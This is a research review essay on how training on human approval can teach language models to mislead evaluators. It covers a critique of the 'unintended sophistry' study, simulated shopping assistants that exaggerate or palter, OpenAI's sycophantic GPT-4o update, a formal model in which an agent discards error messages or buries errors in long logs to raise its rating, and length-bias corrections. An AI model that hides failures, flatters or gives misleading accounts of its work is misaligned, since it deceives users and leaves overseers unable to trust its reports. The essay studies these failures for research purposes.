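When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B. Wen and colleagues had released a version of the model from before this training, and it already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

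Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can process far longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and instructions with the passage still cut. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text seems to explain why the model failed to learn the task. The slight fall in accuracy in the original may have had more to do with the older model or its instructions. They changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

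They did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still write very convincing arguments in the other 28% of cases. Suppose the repaired training raised the false positive rate as much as the original did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Of every 100 answers, people would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones after it. Nobody has measured the repaired model's false positive rate, so this is only an illustration of how the rate can rise while the number of accepted mistakes falls.

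### The reply, and what survives

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argue that real people don't have time to check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates them reasonably well. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything better. They still regard the sophistry as unintended because they neither told the models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception.

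The argument about hurried judges is partly right. The evaluators in the study had time to read only about a fifth of a passage, and a reward model trained on hurried people's judgments would miss some of the same errors. But even a hurried person can search the text for a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the text. The argument also doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers was missing most of the passage. A company that wanted answers about a document would presumably give the model the whole document.

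Chandna and colleagues think the faults make the experiment a case of intended deception. That seems too strong, since a mistake in the code isn't an attempt to produce deception. The disagreement is mainly about whether the training was ordinary. The original paper described it as a standard pipeline, but in the reading task it was not. One commenter on the forum post points out that other papers had cited the work as an example of misleading behaviour that arises naturally.

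People did accept more wrong answers from these trained models, and the control suggests that the proxy rewards were responsible. But the results don't show that ordinary approval training has this effect on reading tasks. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, but the reward model in the other version also wasn't given the passage, so there is little reason to trust that version more.

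The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is thin, because it comes from ten evaluators and the difference between the two versions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward also came from two easy tests meant to simulate a hurried programmer's checks, not from a reward model trained on human approval.

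The case for unintended sophistry therefore needs other evidence.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Some comes from experiments with shopping assistants. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which a customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of every product, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement has a utility of −1. Otherwise,

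utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

A customer who pays £1,000 when a suitable television was available for £800 has a utility of 0.8.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the assistant. They used a larger language model instead of people to play the customer and choose the better of two conversations. For one version, the larger model chose right after the conversations, as in ordinary RLHF. For the other, they first told it whether the simulated purchase had met the requirement. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

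A customer's judgement straight after a conversation depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by making the product sound better than it is. If the judgement is based on a simulated outcome instead, exaggeration doesn't improve it, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulation relies on the assistant's own imperfect knowledge of the world.

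As ordinary training progressed, simulated customers became more satisfied while their utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly reported that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

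| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the approval ratings in the first row would have found no real difference between the two assistants, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

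This is better evidence than the reading task, because the assistant had the facts and the customers were real people. But the judges during training were simulated, and the participants chose from fixed questions and read replies generated in advance. Hindsight also works best when the outcome is quick and clear. A shop can find out within a day whether a television has 8K resolution, but a manager may not discover for years that a contract summary missed a clause. The customers also couldn't see the product data, which is a different problem from having more material than they could read.

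### Padding did less harm than selective truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, separates padding from other ways of misleading a customer. It examined models trained on immediate feedback in the same shop. The researchers took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth. They controlled what the assistant's data contained about the feature the customer wanted, for the cheapest product in each scenario. The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B assistant told the customer the product had the feature.

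| Feature in the assistant's data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training could have confused the model about which features the products had. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly, as a multiple-choice question, and recorded the probability it gave to the feature being present. Their index is

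Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and what the assistant told the customer. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the model's own estimate exactly, and 1 means that they are unrelated to it. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. The model still had much of the information, but its claims depended on it less. A model that always asserted the opposite of its own estimate would also score 0, so a high index indicates indifference to the truth and not systematic lying.

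Liang and colleagues then used an AI judge, o3-mini, to label four kinds of misleading text. They estimated how each kind changed the customer's utility, with the others held constant.

| Kind of text | Effect on utility before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering (true statements that give a false impression) | −0.49 | −0.89 |
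| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

All four became more common after training. Empty rhetoric, the closest of them to verbosity, did no measurable harm to customers' decisions. Paltering did the most harm, and it takes few words. An assistant can mislead an investor in a single sentence by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk, and cutting unnecessary words from that sentence would not fix the omission.

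This is evidence against the idea that approval training misleads people mainly through padding, but it isn't conclusive. The customers read a few short replies and had no other decisions waiting, so the experiment couldn't have detected overload. The labels are also unreliable. When people labelled the same kinds of text, they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. Labelling errors would tend to make a real effect look smaller, so the experiment could have missed some harm caused by empty rhetoric.

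The increases in all four kinds of text were also much smaller on two broader sets of prompts than in the shop where the models had trained. The large increases in the shop may therefore be weak evidence about assistants with more varied training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example from Lambert, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model congratulated them on stepping into something very big.

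OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The amplification theorem of Shapira and colleagues suggests that even a slight preference for agreeable answers could have been enough to make the model more sycophantic.

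The tests before release also relied partly on approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

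This is the strongest evidence that approval can mislead a developer outside the laboratory, since the feedback came from real users and OpenAI did not intend to release a flattering model. But OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't say how much the new reward contributed. The users were also rating their own conversations, whereas most RLHF relies on paid raters who compare answers to someone else's question. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but consider it an open question how much training on raters' judgements does the same.

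OpenAI's account doesn't mention longer answers, and flattery can be brief. Flattery is also easier to notice than a mistake in the middle of a long report. OpenAI had enough signs of the problem to act within two days of the full release. A user who never discovers a mistake has no reason to press thumbs-down, so the same feedback would take much longer to reveal that a model's errors had become harder to find.

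## Models in which too much is shown without any plan to hide

People who rate an AI agent's work usually see only a summary or a log, so they rate what they believe happened. In 2024, Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation and proved that training on such ratings can go wrong in two ways. The agent may make its work look better than it is, or it may give up some of the work's real value to prove that the work is good. They call the second problem overjustification, and it can produce too much text even if the agent hides nothing and the evaluator would rather read less.

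### What the evaluator sees and what happened

In the model, an agent's run is a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". Each run s has a true value G(s), the rating an evaluator would give it if they knew everything. The evaluator sees only observations, such as the lines of a log, and different runs can produce the same log. They therefore assign a probability to each run that might have produced what they saw, and rate the average:

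G_obs(s) = average of G over the runs the evaluator thinks possible after seeing the log of s

Suppose a log could come from a run worth 10 or a run worth 0, and the evaluator thinks both are equally likely. The evaluator then rates either run 5. A reward model trained on this evaluator's comparisons learns the rating, G_obs, rather than the true value, G, however many comparisons it gets. RLHF then selects the policy with the highest average rating, J_obs, although the developer wanted the one with the highest average true value, J.

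The gap between rating and value can go either way:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

The worthless run above has an overestimation error of 5, and the good run an underestimation error of 5. Averaging over all the runs a policy produces gives the policy's own errors. Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true value:

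- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher average rating.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower average true value.

An everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the details, the adviser learns more about last week, but they have no time to plan the next one.

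### Why one of the two faults must appear

The central theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy with the highest average rating to one with the highest true value, where neither is best by the other measure. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-rated one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors can be above zero for any run, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

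average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The best-rated policy has a higher rating (J_obs) and a lower true value (J) than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the best-rated policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher rating is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower true value is overjustification.

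The theorem classifies failures but doesn't measure how common they are, and it doesn't apply when the truly best policy also gets the best rating. A misleading appearance isn't always a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training produces the best policy even though its work looks better than it is, and another in which training produces an inferior policy whose work looks worse than it is. They also give a case in which no rule for choosing between observations would lead training to the best policy, because the best outcome looks the same as a worse one.

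### An agent that hides its errors

In the first of their two main examples, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics chip and then CUDA, software that lets other programs use the chip. After installing the drivers, it can stop, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages. The agent gets 1 point for installing the drivers. If it tries to install CUDA, it gains 10 points if the installation works and loses 5 if it fails, or 6 if the failure is hidden.

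If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed attempt. Let h be the probability they give to a hidden failure. They rate the log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

A visible failure gets −4, so a hidden one looks better whenever h is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure the agent is hiding a failure will reward it for hiding it.

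The table gives the average true value and the average rating of each policy in two situations.

| After installing the drivers, the agent… | CUDA works 50% of the time, h = 50%: value / rating | CUDA works 10% of the time, h = 90%: value / rating |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs the result | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

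When CUDA is as likely to work as to fail, training selects the agent that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. When CUDA rarely works and the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping gets the worst rating because it looks like a cover-up. Training therefore selects the agent that tries to install CUDA openly and fails nine times in ten. This is overjustification in the form of an unnecessary task rather than unnecessary words.

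### An agent that proves too much

In the second example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the installer prints only errors. A verbose option makes it describe every step, which the evaluator would rather not see if the installation succeeded.

Simplified numbers make the incentive easy to see. Say a success is worth 5, a failure −5, and a verbose log costs 1. The installation has worked. If the agent prints nothing, the evaluator gives a probability p that silence means success, and otherwise assumes a failure that left no message. They rate silence at

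5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

A verbose log removes the evaluator's doubt about whether the agent succeeded and is rated 5 − 1 = 4. Silence is rated 10p − 5, where p is the evaluator's confidence that a silent agent succeeded, so training selects verbose logs whenever p is below 0.9. The true value of a success is 5 if silent and 4 if logged, so silence is better by 1 whatever the evaluator believes. An evaluator who is 80% confident that a silent agent succeeded rates silence at 3, so by logging, the agent gives up one point of real value to gain one point of approval.

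This evaluator has no length bias. They dislike long logs, mark them down for the full time needed to read them, and would always pick the shorter of two logs with the same content. But they also distrust logs that leave things out, so a developer could remove every trace of length bias from the ratings and still end up with an agent that writes too much.

A small difference in rating may be enough to favour logging. At p = 0.89, silence gets 3.9 and the log gets 4. If these points are on the same scale as the reward, then with a KL weight of 0.04 the 0.1-point gap multiplies the odds of logging by about 12.

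The evaluator's distrust of silence can also grow as the agent responds to it. Suppose 80 of 100 installations succeed, 20 fail without a message, and the agent logs nothing. An evaluator who knows these figures sets p, the probability that a silent installation succeeded, at 0.8. If the agent starts to log half of its successes, 40 successes and 20 failures remain silent, and p drops to 0.67. If it logs three quarters of them, p drops to 0.5. Each step makes silence look worse, so training favors logging more strongly. Lang and colleagues prove that ratings would be right on average if the evaluator knew each policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

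The threshold of 0.9 comes from the simplified numbers. In Lang and colleagues' version, every failure leaves an error message, and silence means either that NumPy is installed or that the agent skipped it. Skipping is worth 5 less than success, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 1. If attempts work half the time and a verbose log also carries a penalty of 1, training selects verbose logs only when p is below 0.3. Above that, it selects an agent that never installs NumPy, because the evaluator gives it credit for an installation that didn't happen. More trust therefore replaces overjustification with deceptive inflation.

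Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the choices of simulated evaluators. The results matched the theory in every case of the CUDA example and in all but four cases of the NumPy example. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulated worlds had only a few states, so the results are weak evidence of how often large language models overjustify.

There is some evidence that real raters behave like the evaluator in the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about what an agent can do significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could influence those beliefs. If so, p may depend on what a developer tells the raters before they start.

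A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could also correct for those beliefs. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated evaluator's beliefs into the training, the agent learned the truly best policy in three of four test settings, including both NumPy ones. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds. In that setting, the evaluator sees the same log of a successful installation whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so how it values each case can't be inferred from its choices.

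### A reader who can't finish

The evaluator in these examples reads every line. A long log carries a fixed penalty for them but never makes their judgement worse. In the NumPy example it improves their judgement, since the underestimation error falls to zero. The model can therefore explain excess output, but not overload.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who reviewed AI agents' work afterwards mostly skimmed it. They used the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and took test results as a sign that the code was correct. The study describes these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that overseers face a massive amount of relevant material, and that mental overload pushes people towards shortcuts.

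*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) allows for an evaluator who sees everything and still misjudges it, such as someone checking a proof that is too hard for them. An evaluator with too little time can misjudge it in the same way.

If an evaluator always stops reading after 50 lines, their observation is those 50 lines, and the theorem applies as before. An error message on line 180 is as invisible to them as one that the agent discarded. In the simplified example, a short log that ends in an error gets −5. If the error comes after line 50 of a verbose log, and the evaluator is 80% confident that the run succeeded, the log gets 10 × 0.8 − 5 − 1 = 2. The agent gains seven points even though the full record is available. Training could then favour long logs with late errors, even if no developer wanted that and no model planned it. If the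 evaluator reads random parts of the log instead, the theorem no longer strictly applies, because the same run can produce different observations, but a buried error is still more likely to be missed.

Raters' limited attention can also weaken the incentive to write verbose logs. If raters never opened them, a model would get no higher rating for writing one than for writing nothing. But a rater in training usually has only one or two logs to look at and may well read enough to find the proof of success, so training can still select for verbose logs.

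Suppose ten agents working for one manager each install a package, and one installation fails. By default, the manager receives only the failed agent's error message. With verbose logging, the manager receives ten long logs, one of which contains the error. A manager who has time to read only five, chosen at random, will miss the error half the time. This is overload, even though a distrustful rater would have preferred each of the nine successful logs to no output.

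### Many senders and one reader

Crowding doesn't remove the incentive to log. Suppose the manager also rates the ten agents, and rates an unread log the same as silence. At p = 0.8, a successful agent's log gets 4 if the manager reads it and 3, the same as silence, if not. If the manager reads half the logs, the average is 3.5. Logging earns a higher average rating than silence as long as there is any chance that the manager will read the log.

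Economists have studied the same problem in advertising. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a reader's attention as common property, like a fishing ground that anyone may use. It reports that 46% of bulk mail in the United States goes unopened.

In their model, each sender decides whether to send one message. Sending costs γ, and the sender gains π only if the reader opens the message. The reader can't tell messages apart beforehand, so they open φ of the n messages at random, and each message has a φ/n chance. Senders with the most to gain send first, and others join until the last one, who gains π(n) from being read, only just breaks even:

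(φ/n) × π(n) = γ

Each new message makes the reader less likely to open any of the others. Senders ignore this loss because it falls on other senders. The reader opens messages until the effort of opening one more exceeds the average benefit of a message. If poor messages lower that average, the reader opens fewer.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 possible senders, whose gains from being read fall evenly from £10 to nothing. The reader always opens 100 messages, and each message costs 25p to send. The formula gives 800 messages sent, of which 700 go unread. The table shows what happens if the sender must also pay a charge.

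| Cost to the sender, with charge | Messages sent | Share read | Average gain per message read | Total gain after the 25p costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25p (no charge) | 800 | 12.5% | £6.00 | £400 |
| £1 | 500 | 20% | £7.50 | £625 |
| £4 | 200 | 50% | £9.00 | £850 |
| £9 | 100 | 100% | £9.50 | £925 |

The reader does the same amount of work in every row, but the charge drives away the senders with the least to gain, so the remaining messages are worth more. The last column leaves out the charge because it transfers money without using anything up. At £1 a message, the senders keep £250 between them, down from £400 before the charge, unless someone returns the money to them.

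Anderson and de Palma prove that a small charge for sending messages raises the total benefit whenever the reader leaves some unread, provided that the messages senders gain least from are no more useful to the reader than the rest. If those messages are less useful to the reader, the charge also improves the average message, so the reader opens more and benefits too. If the reader already opens everything, a small subsidy for sending does better than a charge, because senders ignore what the reader gains. These results hold even if the reader can roughly sort the messages before opening them.

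Charging senders can't produce the best outcome by itself, because readers also stop too early. They ignore what senders lose when a message goes unread. The best outcome would also require paying readers to read more, but they could take the money and only claim to have read. A company that pays people to review AI-written work has the same problem.

*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) models senders who choose among many readers and know something about who will be interested. A charge for sending messages leads each sender to drop the readers least likely to care. Senders then face less competition for the readers who matter most to them, so they can all gain even if nobody refunds the charge, as long as they know their readers well enough. The charge also shifts the work of screening from readers to senders, who already know what their messages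 contain.

*Competition for attention in the information (overload) age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012) finds that there is too much advertising overall, but that the total levels off even as more industries start to advertise. Advertising is highest when consumers are moderately attentive. Presumably, inattentive consumers see few ads, while attentive ones compare prices, which leaves less profit to advertise for. Advertisers pay for each ad, so crowding eventually makes another ad unprofitable. An AI agent faces almost no such limit on adding paragraphs unless its training penalizes length.

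The problem also occurs inside organisations, where everyone supposedly works towards the same ends. *The challenge of organizational bulk email systems* (Kong and Konstan, 2024) presents an economic model of mass email to employees, who often waste time on poorly targeted messages. The model includes the reputation of each email channel. An AI agent's reports could acquire a reputation too, and a manager who found nothing useful in the last twenty may not open the next one, even if it is important.

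A company that runs all of its own agents can still have this problem, because approval training usually scores each answer separately. No answer loses points for keeping someone from reading another, so even a single model can write as if it were many competing senders. The company does have a reason to limit its agents' reports, just as the owner of a television channel limits ads because too many would drive viewers away. The three-request limit at Apache DataFusion works somewhat like a charge, since a contributor who submits a weak change uses up a place that a better one could have taken.

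Charging senders for text would work less well if the most useful messages were the ones they least wanted to send. In advertising, the two sides' interests partly overlap because both can gain from a sale. An agent trained on approval may lose approval by admitting a mistake, even if the admission is what its principal most needs to read. If the agent were charged for every sentence, the admission could be one of the first things it cut.

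## Removing length bias and what takes its place

The simplest way to charge a model for text is to subtract a fixed amount from its reward for every token it writes:

corrected reward = reward − λ × number of tokens

Suppose again that a reward model adds 0.002 points for each extra token, which was enough to lengthen the average answer by 180 tokens. Setting the per-token penalty λ at 0.002 removes the incentive, and the average length stays the same as it was at the start. Setting it at 0.003 overcorrects, making the average answer 90 tokens shorter than at the start. The developer has to guess how much of the credit for length is undeserved, and the same λ has to suit both a yes-or-no question and a request for a detailed plan.

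Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty in 2023, along with other changes to the training and the preference data, and no intervention worked in every setting. Balancing the lengths in the preference data, for example, gave a model that won 57% of simulated comparisons with ordinary PPO on Stack but only 44% on RLCD. On WebGPT, PPO did not raise the reward.

### Corrections inside the reward model

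ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, whose sum has to predict which answer the raters chose:

score = quality head + length head

Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with the answer's length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head, so the policy's reward excludes the part of the score that tracked length.

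ODIN and the fixed penalty both assume that the score rises linearly with length. But in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that their reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A penalty that is right for short answers would therefore subtract too much from the scores of long ones.

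Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve and then removes it. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Next they train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict its score. Finally they continue training the reward model with a second term in its loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) + |ρ(score, score predicted from length)|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The first term keeps the model in agreement with the raters, and the second penalises any pattern in the scores that length alone could predict. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small one can adapt as the bias changes.

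Zhao and colleagues compared the three corrections on the same data. The table gives their results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. For the last two columns, each reward model picked the best of eight answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks with the starting model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
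|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Overall accuracy stayed close to 70%. FiMi-RM became less accurate where length had been a helpful clue and more accurate where length had been misleading. Its win rate is only about one point higher than ODIN's here, though it was three points higher on a second model, Gemma 2 9B. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend partly on length, so reducing the correlation to zero may also remove credit that some long answers deserve.

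### Corrections to the comparisons

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the training pairs instead. Say a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They produce several versions of A and B with the same meaning but a different length, for example by deleting filler or repeating a point, and check how often the preference reverses:

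flip ratio = reversed preferences / comparisons made

If the ratio is above one half, they conclude that A won because of its length. They then add to the training data a pair in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length. They also add pairs of equal-length responses in which A beats a version of itself with worse content, so that the reward model learns to score responses by their content.

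The method assumes that when two answers are equally long, any remaining preference reflects their content. A rewrite can break this assumption if it drops a detail or sounds more certain than the original. A classifier checks that the rewrite keeps the original meaning, but it could miss a small change in tone.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, review 30 papers that try to correct reward models or preference training. They report that this method raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened its answers, though only on one 3-billion-parameter model.

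Response-conditioned comparison, which Cai and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, keeps the answer fixed and varies the request. A 150-word answer should score higher after "Explain clause 14 in at most 200 words" than after "Explain clause 14 in at most 50 words". From such pairs, a reward model can learn to treat length as something the user may ask for and not as a sign of quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy trained with PPO on the reward model's scores did better than the baseline. The approach suits people who want a long answer, but most requests don't mention length, and the reward model still has to infer what those users would want.

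Other groups don't always reproduce the gains that a method's developers report. In the original tests, ODIN's policies beat uncorrected ones at the same length. When another group re-implemented ODIN on WebGPT, its ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues' ODIN policy had a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy and 17.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. Because their policy did worse than the model it started from, their re-implementation may have failed, so the result is weak evidence about ODIN itself.

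### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

These methods all aim to weaken the link between length and reward. Even if they succeed, they may leave the policy worse, because a reward model usually has more than one flaw, and a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may exploit another flaw instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it with the fixed penalty, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the newer Skywork reward models, and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on open questions from TriviaQA, where the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right.

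| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but it also lowered accuracy on open questions by 15 percentage points. The model became slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

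Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence rose by only 4.

Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the length penalty discouraged hedging. Models tend to write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications, and earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. Dropping the qualifications would both shorten the response and raise its reward. This could explain why confidence rose, but it is less clear why a length penalty would make a model get trivia questions wrong, since right and wrong answers are both only a few words long.

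The experiment didn't test whether the reward model's tendency to reward confidence caused the change, or measure whether the penalised models refused to answer more often. The four runs with the larger penalty also seem to have differed a lot, since the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions is 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a check on length won't reveal, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. It covers only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

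A reward for brevity might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the GRPO runs, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

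### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify what a correction does by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. They measure how true quality differs between the two, and check whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one has changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
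|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If accuracy on open questions measures true quality and stated confidence is an unwanted feature, the run with the larger penalty shows harmful substitution. It would be overcorrection if, for example, the penalty were so large that the model left out facts the reader needs, but its answers did not change in any other way.

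These outcomes call for different remedies. A developer who has overcorrected can try a smaller penalty and see whether quality recovers, though it may not if the credit for length was partly deserved. After a substitution, the developer also has to correct the second flaw, which may bring out a third. Contaminated success is probably the easiest outcome to overlook, because the policy really has improved and nobody has a reason to look further.

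The outcome can also depend on the data a developer used to estimate the bias. The same correction method may succeed when fitted to AI judgements but fail when fitted to human judgements, or the reverse.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it ranks the better of two answers first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

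Their proof uses a simple imaginary world in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds up the three, and the correction removes length:

reward before correction = length + confidence + quality

reward after correction = confidence + quality

Training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Let c be the covariance of length with quality among the starting model's answers, and d the covariance of length with confidence. Confidence and quality are unrelated. Training on the original reward raises average quality by (c + 1)/β, and training on the corrected reward raises it by 1/β, so

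change in quality due to the correction = −c/β

change in confidence due to the correction = −d/β

The result depends entirely on how length, quality and confidence are correlated in the starting model's answers. The table shows four starting models, with β = 1.

| The starting model's longer answers are… | c | d | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse and equally confident | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
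| worse and less confident | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| slightly better and less confident | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| better and equally confident | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The test set contains answers from another source and is the same in all four rows, as are the reward model and the correction. Any score that a developer computes from these three is therefore the same in all four rows, even though the correction helps two of the models and harms the other two. Adding more test answers, or measuring more features of them, would not make the score differ between rows.

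The two middle rows reverse the sign that d has in Lamparth and colleagues' example, where longer answers are more confident and the correction makes the policy less confident. Their definition counts any change in another unwanted feature as substitution, even a welcome one. The proof works with either sign, but it would be odd to criticize a correction for also making a model less overconfident.

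Test sets also can't detect a change in the scale of a reward model's scores. If a correction halves every score, all rankings and measures of accuracy stay the same, but the policy then trains as if β had doubled, so it stays closer to its starting point.

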